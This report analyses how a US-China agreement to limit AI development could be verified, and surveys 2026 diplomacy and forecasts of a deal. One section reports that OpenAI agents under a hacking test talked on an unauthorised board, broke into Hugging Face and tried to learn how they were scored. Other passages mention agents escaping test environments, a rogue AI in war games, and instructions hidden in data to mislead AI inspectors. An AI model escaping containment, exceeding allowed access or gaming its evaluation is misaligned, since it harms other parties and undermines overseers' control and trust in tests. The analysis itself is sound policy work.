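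Some rules also require judgement. Software can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but not whether somebody is using it for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya suggests putting AI inspectors in the sealed room, though the data they read might contain instructions meant to mislead them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could eventually replace the room, but they are still slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text.

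Even perfect monitoring would show only whether a country followed the rules. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must still show that limiting training, or requiring a certain score on a safety test, makes AI less dangerous. Scher and Thiergart call the science of safety testing immature.

### Informants, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect cheating on its own, so a cheating party would have to evade all six.

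The layers are less independent against a secret data centre, because taps and sensors work only where inspectors have installed them. Chips missing from the registry might reveal an undeclared site, but otherwise finding it would depend mostly on people.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and governments have used both. How well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person in a covert project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that someone exposes it that year is about 63% with 1,000 people, but under 10% with 100. A small, closely watched team could therefore stay hidden for years, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even a very large project sometimes can.

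### What is ready and what is not

The main estimates fit together fairly well, though they count somewhat different things.

| Method or goal | When it could be ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Almost at once | Baker and colleagues |
| Chip registry | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Simple monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
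| Secure processors fitted to existing chips | Two to three years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on training and use in data centres generally | A few years of intense work | Harack and colleagues |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | Maybe after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons | Only limited checks even after five years | Harack and colleagues |

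The most optimistic entry is "several months." Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The two claims are compatible, since a device that a company might install within months could still be defeated by a foreign intelligence service. A government should probably plan around the longer estimate. The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people contributed to them. Aaron Scher is a co-author of the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both reports of July 2025, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Mauricio Baker for comments.

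Many of the parts for Cankaya's system already exist. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for legal wiretapping. Nuclear researchers have built sealed instruments that examine a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or a no. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that strips hidden signals from network traffic. The complete system is still being designed, though, and nobody has yet made some of its components, including a version of the Rice device fixed in hardware.

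Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site like Colossus, that would be less than $700 million, or ideally $70 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. No trial has shown that anyone can meet these design targets. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for developing the technology that *AI 2040* needs.

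Scher and Thiergart partly answer the objection that the technology is unfinished by arguing that more access can often substitute for missing devices. Inspectors could live at a data centre, watch the chips and see the code, if the host allowed it. This makes an early agreement possible, but governments would have to grant the most access early on, when trust between them is lowest.

Work done before an agreement would therefore make the first year much easier. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Researchers from both countries have already begun studying the subject together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two governments could and couldn't check.

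### A hidden project of 500,000 chips

*AI 2040* estimates how much a cheat could hide. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan would trace 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 3 million. The covert project in the story has only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world's total.

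The smaller number is defensible, because a single government would not control every untraced chip. Some would be broken or miscounted, and others would belong to somebody else. But it is nearer the low end of the authors' range. They estimate, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the US unambiguous evidence. Their median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the project is discovered later. The range assumes that American officials carry out the plan well, and the authors say that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

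Hiding the project would take some effort. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need about 350 megawatts before cooling, slightly more than Colossus used in 2025. Newer chips would need less power, about a third as much after four years of improvement at the rate reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The owner could also divide the chips among several sites.

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, 200 times the covert project's 500,000. Tom Davidson assumes that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. On that assumption, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take the covert project roughly 40 years, or about 12 if it had all 3 million untraced chips. At the low end of Davidson's range, these figures fall to about 18 and 7 years. Since the deal has to last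 11 years, the covert project looks manageable with 500,000 chips but quite worrying with 3 million.

Better algorithms could let a covert team catch up even in the comfortable version. If the team had access to every improvement, and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate of about threefold a year, its 500,000 chips could do as much after about five years as all the research chips of 2029 could do at the start (3^4.8 is about 200). In the scenario, the 2029 chips were about to produce superintelligence. If regulators held the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, catching up would take about 13 years.

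*AI 2040* proposes preventing this by banning some research on algorithms. A hidden team would struggle to rediscover the banned methods, since testing ideas takes compute, but it could steal them or hire people who know them. It would also have most of the permitted methods, because companies would have to publish them. A stolen model would save it years of work.

The paper responds that the world will get better at finding such projects, and predicts that improved lie detectors and private auditing tools will make everyone confident by 2040 that none exists. That may happen, but neither technology is reliable enough today for the argument to depend on them so heavily. The timing of the deal may matter more. One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts when AI already does most AI research, because the hidden team would then begin with methods that are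 nearly good enough.

### Inspection as espionage

Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse inspections of AI because inspectors would see too much. Cankaya's design partly addresses this objection, since the inspecting country normally receives only hashes and short verdicts. The weak point is the sealed room, which would bring a company's model and its customers' data together with computers that a rival power controls. Cankaya accepts that practically no leaks from the room could be tolerated, and that even a few bits of information could matter.

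Military data centres are even harder to verify. Exempting them from a treaty would make them the obvious place to cheat, but covering them would require the military to admit foreign equipment to sites that handle state secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, and researching containerised data centres that inspectors could check before the military moves them to a secret location.

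Harack and colleagues and Vaynman and Volpe both think that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. They disagree mainly about data centres, where the machines stay in one place and the parties can build the checks around them.

### Surveillance of people who use AI

After *AI 2040* came out, several critics objected that tracking chips would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by listing the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run.

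The essay compares this to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and admit inspectors. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but few people would call them dystopian. The author guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, while the price of computing falls by about 30% a year.

Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first. An H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one. The plan estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments might have to limit it or have manufacturers redesign the chips.

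*Astral Codex Ten* concedes some costs. The plan would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, and a less idealistic government might adopt that ban but drop the rule that research must be published, which is meant to keep power spread out. The essay also points out that some of what critics fear already happens. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring makers of certain chips to verify who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips. OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

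This answer is good for factories and chip buyers but less convincing for the people who use AI, because a treaty that forbids certain uses requires a person or program to look at what people ask. Cankaya's system requires the owner to keep its customers' data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the other country may ask to check it. *AI 2040* calls for consumer AI services to keep no data at all, so the two can't both apply to the same conversations. A treaty that checked only whether chips were training a model could avoid most of this conflict, but it would miss some of the dangerous uses that governments care about.

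To reduce the danger of abuse, Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which leaves out most universities and small companies. Verification would still cover the large AI services that most people use.

### From an alarm to a response

A check may fail because a chip made an error, the checking software has a fault, or somebody cheated, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If one check in a million failed by accident, a system that ran a million checks a day would raise about one false alarm a day. Governments would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every alarm as a violation, but would make cheating safe if they accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants tests to establish which errors are normal, and an agreed series of investigations to decide whether the cause was error or malice, but leaves the political side of that procedure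 open.

As in the formal models, verification deters cheating only if a country would lose more by getting caught than it could expect to gain by cheating. A country that no longer minds getting caught can expel the inspectors. It would still have its chips, and with expert-level AI it might be only months from superintelligence. Inspectors can give the other side some warning, but it needs a response it can carry out in that time.

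One proposal is to build the response to a violation into the chips. In *AI 2040*, each country can shut off the other's chips, with cruder switches in place until that technology is ready. Harack and colleagues see building enforcement into an agreement as a way to make it more robust. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices that both monitor and punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. This would protect a country from a rival that wanted to halt its economy on a pretext, but it would also slow the response and might let an ally of the cheating country block it. None of these switches would stop a covert project that had removed them from its chips.

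## What governments and AI companies have said and done

Monitoring equipment is useful only if two governments agree to install it, and scenarios mostly assume that they will. The public record up to early December 2026 shows how far leaders have moved toward such an agreement and what reasons they give for going no further.

International summits on AI safety began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans. The US and Britain refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later focused more on AI's benefits than its dangers. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel of 40 experts, despite US objections, and a regular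 dialogue on AI governance. None of these summits or UN bodies can limit what anyone builds, so limits would probably have to come from direct talks between the US and China.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed.

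Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). An essay from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai still called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. American specialists were less optimistic, and the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford, describes the promise of the new channels as "uncertain".

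Distrust was high around the visit, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of the reasons. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent. The leaders still agreed to talk, which suggests that hostility between the countries doesn't rule out small agreements, though it is weak evidence about larger ones.

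On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The negotiators left export controls on chips out of the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This probably made the channel easier to agree on, but it also means that the two governments have yet to start on chip export controls, which a slowdown would depend on.

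These exchanges took place within the trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). One advantage of this arrangement is that the trade teams already meet often and have authority from both presidents. But AI safety then shares an agenda with tariffs and may suffer during trade disputes.

Xi was in the US from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. This was before the White House published its list of results late that night and China published its own the next day.

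### What the two governments put in writing

The American and Chinese texts on AI are two or three sentences long and nearly identical. The table also includes the leaders' later statements from Shenzhen.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
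| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Human control, November | Bessent, on television: people must be involved in military decisions | Xi, in the official account: AI must always remain under human control |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |
| Inspection or other verification | None | None |

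The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's version, published hours later, uses "AI" throughout. The name itself has no practical consequences, but the two governments gave different accounts of the one term they were supposed to have settled. A treaty would need them to agree on the meaning of terms such as "training run", which a country could benefit considerably from interpreting in its own way.

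Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list, places AI seventh of eight items, though the order may mean nothing. It also includes a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which could matter as much in an AI emergency as the AI channel does.

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's model copies itself to servers outside the company but within China. Reporting this would reveal how capable the model is and how badly the company guards it, but if Beijing stayed silent and the model spread, Washington would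 be unprepared. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide case by case whether to report, and will usually be tempted to say nothing until the other is about to find out anyway.

After the summit, Kratsios wrote in a post that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. While this policy lasts, it excludes most versions of a joint project or an international inspectorate, though it doesn't strictly exclude a deal between two countries that each regulate their own companies, as in *AI 2040*.

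### The Shenzhen meeting and its unwritten guardrails

On 10 November Bessent said the administration wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development.

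Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump spoke of an agreement on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails", but gave no details. He also said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. Given the administration's vocabulary, they might have been discussing machines that surpass people or AI in general.

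On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails cover only a few uses of AI, and the one example officials have given concerns a particular use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, he also described the rule as covering only "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two versions differ greatly, since a drone that picks its own target would break the first but probably not the second.

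China's official account mentions no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's position and includes no reply from Trump. Voice of America reported in November that the military understanding was not in any of the written statements released after the talks.

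Both governments published the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, which covered a single decision. The 2026 understanding covers far more, but as far as outsiders can tell, the only record of it is one side's recollection. Compliance would also be among the hardest to check, because the software that lets a weapon act alone can be hidden in the weapon. Both governments would give up little by complying, since generals usually want to keep command of their own forces and the understanding doesn't slow AI development.

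There has been little follow-up. Another exchange was due in November under the September texts, and Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a dialogue session. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where decisions on tariffs and the trade truce are also pending.

In three meetings over six months, the two governments agreed first to talk, then to a channel with no threshold for its use, and then to a rule with no text. This is more than they had at the start of the year, but all of these agreements are of the kind that requires the least from each government. This isn't strong evidence against a scenario such as *AI 2040*, whose deal comes only in 2029, but it doesn't support the idea that the larger concessions have begun.

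### What followed the break-in at Hugging Face

Many scenarios rely on a warning shot to create political will, and one occurred in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

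On 28 July employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. The US proposed its incident channel to China the same month. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

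Some of these events clearly led to others, since the Californian lawsuit is about the break-in and the European inquiries are about incidents of that kind. The causal links among the rest are less clear.

The break-in can't have prompted the talks with China, since Trump and Xi had agreed to them in May, but it may have influenced what the talks produced. In May the leaders agreed only to discuss safety, and by September the American side was concentrating on incidents. The break-in could explain that change, but most diplomats would propose a hotline first anyway. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* places the September agreement after "weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation, but doesn't show that the calls led to the agreement.

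The company heads had also been worried for years. In March 2023, Musk called for a six-month pause by signing an open letter. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their support for a slowdown in September 2026 is still a change, because signing a general statement of concern did not commit them to any action. But Amodei based much of his stated case on how capable the models have become and how much researchers could now learn from them, and those reasons would hold without the incident.

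The employees' letter came out the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, so the two could be connected. But its main request is about AI that does AI research, rather than agents that escape from tests. People reacting only to the break-in would probably have asked for better containment.

A warning shot also has to persuade the people who can make binding rules, and its effect on them looks small. Trump had "repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could pose a threat to humanity", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and in September he was still resisting a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up. By November he had accepted some guardrails in principle. Congress has not passed any limit on AI development in response, and neither the US nor China has asked the other for one.

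CFG's fictional Nova incident did far less technical damage than the OpenAI agents did, but it led to a summit within months. One difference is that Nova stole money from ordinary people, whereas the OpenAI agents attacked another AI company during a hacking exercise, which makes it easy to see the episode as a test that went wrong. Barnett and Scher had warned that governments might respond to an incident by fixing the particular fault, and lawsuits about safeguards and inquiries into testing are responses of that kind. There was also no obvious victim abroad, so Beijing had no grievance to raise with Washington.

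The break-in seems to have strengthened people who were already worried and persuaded few others. This one incident can't show what effect a deadlier one would have.

### What the companies have asked for

In his November essay, Amodei turned the steps proposed in September into a plan for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. The government could block a training run that looked too dangerous. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

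The waiting period limits the pace of AI development. If every generation of AI has to wait two or three months, five generations take at least 10 to 15 months longer than they otherwise would, however fast research becomes. Evaluators could use that time to look for signs of misalignment, but the delay alone won't help if nobody can recognise those signs. A company could also try to avoid the delay by making many small improvements and never declaring a much stronger model.

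In *AI 2040* the leading AI companies strongly oppose the slowdown. The support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk differs from that scenario and removes some of the political difficulty. But voicing support requires little of them, because every player in a prisoner's dilemma would like a rule that binds all of them, and can say so while continuing to race until the rule exists. Endorsing a call for a slowdown is also much easier than accepting foreign inspectors or publishing one's research, which *AI 2040* would require.

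A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it supports than its chief executive's writing. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite another part of the draft, which would override some state laws, because that part was not precise enough. The November plan includes a power to block risky training and seems stronger than the October draft, but it is not yet clear whether Anthropic will lobby as hard for it.

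Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers, and a rule that slows every company tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. However, the rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not face them until it had become a serious competitor. Sacks's objection is also about motive, and a rule that benefits the companies proposing it may still reduce the danger. His objection matters for the plausibility of coordination mainly because he has influence with Trump.

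### Interests that work against an agreement

American officials mostly treat their country's lead in AI as a form of safety. Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, also told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Officials who hold this view will welcome a hotline, which doesn't affect the lead, but refuse a shared limit on AI development because it would eventually erase that lead. Anthropic's 2028 scenarios are based on a similar preference for securing the lead first.

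The administration acted on that preference while it prepared for Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at the meeting, but no settlement of the chip dispute.

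In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's report on the draft, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), Bessent has described a sudden realisation in Beijing that open-source AI is riskier than it had thought. The proposal fits his account, and if Chinese leaders have become worried about models that anyone can download, that would be a shared interest to build on. But a government that simply wanted to keep valuable technology from a rival would write much the same rules, and Bessent had reason to make the talks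 look promising.

The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspections, but that offer is losing value. China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own supply, and thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting a shortage so that it can become independent, and would probably not give up that independence for a supply that the next US president could cut off.

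Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, has described two Chinese priorities in testimony, self-reliance and the wide use of AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is an example of the second, with a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would lose less from a capability limit on the most advanced models than one that hopes to win a race to superintelligence. It could probably accept a high limit easily, but it would also have less reason to make sacrifices for one. Letting inspectors into its data centres and chip plants would be a large concession to guard against a danger that it doesn't put first, and would conflict directly with its wish to depend on nobody.

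In *AI 2040*, China agrees mainly because it knows that it is losing, but Chinese commentary in 2026 shows little sign of this belief. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls and thought these would only speed up China's self-sufficiency. State media write for a domestic audience, so Chinese leaders may privately be more pessimistic. Still, Bessent says China's chips are many years behind, and Chinese commentators say the US is frightened. Each government can therefore believe that its position will improve if it waits, which would give it little reason to settle now.

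Companies have money at stake. Citing a Bank of England study, Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Lenders expect AI to earn that money back. Companies could still sell their existing models during a slowdown, but much of the borrowing is based on the expectation that better models will attract more customers.

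A slowdown or any other deal is worth little if a government can't enforce rules on its own territory. The American record is mixed. Smugglers have evaded the export controls on a large scale, and remote access was another way around them before the Commerce Department restricted it in November. The main federal scheme for testing new models is formally voluntary. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government can evidently stop a company within days, but it has no published rule about when it will do so, which leaves foreign governments with nothing to match or rely on.

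### Whether cooperation has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that serious cooperation between the US and China may come only after a crisis. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since the US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed their first test ban treaty in 1963, within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. In 2026, leaders had suffered no disaster and agreed to nothing that required them to give up much, which also fits.

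But this time, the AI channel came before any crisis between the two countries. In the Cuban crisis, both leaders also knew who had put the missiles there, and both could end the danger by ordering their own forces to stop, which might not be true in an AI crisis. A real AI crisis could begin with suspicion of the wrong culprit, as RAND's robot insurgency game did, and destroy the trust that an agreement needs. It could also come too late, if nobody still controlled the AI that caused it.

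Some former American officials told Chow that talks with China give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this view, the US gains from talking now even if no treaty follows, because its officials learn which dangers Chinese experts take seriously and whom to call when something goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues similarly want the two governments to form a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

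This argument supports holding talks but gives less reason to expect much from them. If American officials value the dialogue because it reveals Chinese weaknesses, Chinese officials have a reason to disclose little. Both sides still benefit from knowing how the other tests its models, since an accident in one country could affect the other, and Bessent's agenda for November covered little beyond that. Such exchanges could also help the two governments make better use of a crisis, because the officials responding would already know one another and the technical terms.

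### Regulating at home and inviting China to match

Under another proposal, the US would act without waiting for a crisis or a treaty. It would first pass binding rules for its own companies, publish them in full, and invite China to adopt equivalent ones. The rules might include a waiting period like Amodei's and a limit on how far AI may automate research. If China matched them, both countries could tighten the rules together and begin checking each other's compliance. If it didn't, Congress could let the American rules lapse. Kokotajlo now favours a similar sequence.

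The first step is attractive because it needs no other country's consent. It would also give Beijing evidence, which a speech can't provide, that Washington takes the danger seriously and that American agencies can make powerful companies obey. To respond, China could build on some existing rules. Since 2023 its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Beijing would have to extend those rules, which are largely about content and barely cover models that companies use only internally.

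Governments have given up weapons unilaterally before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, without a treaty. Nobody set up inspections, and there have been doubts ever since about what Russia kept. President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons turned out less well. The Biological Weapons Convention followed within three years, but the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme.

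Trump's objection, that a slowdown would help China catch up, is the main difficulty. How serious it is depends on the size of the American lead and how much of it each delay uses up. 1a3orn estimates the lead at eight months. If each new generation of American models is delayed by 60 to 90 days and China doesn't slow down at all, that lead would be gone after three or four generations. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would last four to twelve generations. Either lead would last longer if Kokotajlo is right that an American slowdown also slows China, but that effect weakens as Chinese developers catch up.

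So the invitation would have a deadline that both governments could estimate. That might make Chinese leaders take it more seriously, or it might persuade them to wait a year and take the lead without giving anything up. A rule that lapses automatically if China hasn't matched it by a stated date would make waiting less attractive, but it would also give American companies that dislike the rule a reason to hope China refuses.

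## Probabilities that forecasters, authors and the public assign

*AI 2040* sets out the most detailed plan for a US-China agreement, but five of its six authors think it probably won't happen. In a supplement that Hamamoto reports, the five gave odds for each course the United States might take. They put Plan A, the verified slowdown, at between 3% and 15%. All five considered Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, the most likely course, though Thomas Larsen gave it 50% and Eli Lifland 25%.

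*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo from late July 2026, gives slightly higher odds. Its summary puts the authors' estimate at 5% to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more possible deals. By 3 August, according to the host of Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo didn't dispute either figure.

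| Who gave the estimate | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five authors of *AI 2040* | Plan A happens | 3–15% |
| The same five | Plan D happens | 25–50% |
| The authors, in the interview summary | Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Plan A happens | 18% |
| The authors' analysis, as a critic reports it | The deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, if made | about 48% |
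| Kokotajlo, in the interview summary | Total catastrophe, if Plan A happens | about 15% |
| Individual authors of *AI 2040* | Misaligned AI takes over, if Plan A happens | 19–30% |

### What counts as an agreement

Plan A is only one kind of binding US-China limit on AI development, so the chance of any such limit is at least as high as the chance of Plan A. The supplement counts Plan S, the full halt, under "Other", so an author who gave Plan A 15% and a halt 5% would put the chance of either at 20%. The published ranges don't show what probability any author gave a halt. It is also unclear where the supplement would count the domestic-regulation-first sequence that Kokotajlo now prefers. The chance of some agreement about AI is 100%, because the two governments have already agreed to a hotline.

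After the July incident, Kokotajlo lowered the probability of Plan D by ten percentage points but raised that of Plan A by only three. The other seven points must have gone to outcomes such as sabotage, a brief slowdown by the leading company, domestic regulation or a halt. The odds of Plan A rose from 15:85 to 18:82, a factor of about 1.24, while the odds of Plan D fell by a factor of about 1.7. So Kokotajlo saw the summer's events mostly as evidence against a full-speed race, and only slightly as evidence for a deal with China.

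Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the most encouraging developments were the employees' petition and the approving response from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the other interview, Kokotajlo said that the Trump administration had been more willing to overrule AI companies than expected. Kokotajlo still thought any major deal with China was unlikely, and guessed that total research transparency was the least likely part of the plan.

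The AI Futures Project's own war games produced agreements too. In about four of the last hundred or so, a rogue AI frightened governments into shutting down most data centres, and an international group was working out how to restart them safely when the game ran out of time. By then the US, China or both were running a small covert project. These results don't imply a 4% chance of an agreement, because the presidents reversed course and cooperated after an alarming event in many other games, though usually too late. Most of the games also began only a few months before AI automated AI research, which left little time for diplomacy.

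### The odds that a deal would last

Dave Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the AI 2040 authors' own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which leaves a 52% chance that it stays in good order. If the chance of reaching a deal at all is 5% to 20%, the chance of reaching one that stays in good order for ten years is about 3% to 10%. With the authors' narrower range of 3% to 15%, it is about 2% to 8%.

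The two numbers can be multiplied because the 48% applies only if there is a deal. They don't quite match, though, because the 5% to 20% includes deals that only resemble Plan A, and a simpler deal might last longer or break sooner. A deal that collapses after eight years also counts as a failure here, even though the world would have gained eight years of safety research. Kokotajlo expects a collapse to leave people no worse off than if they had never made the deal, and perhaps somewhat better off. Critics who worry about the extra computing power built in the meantime would disagree.

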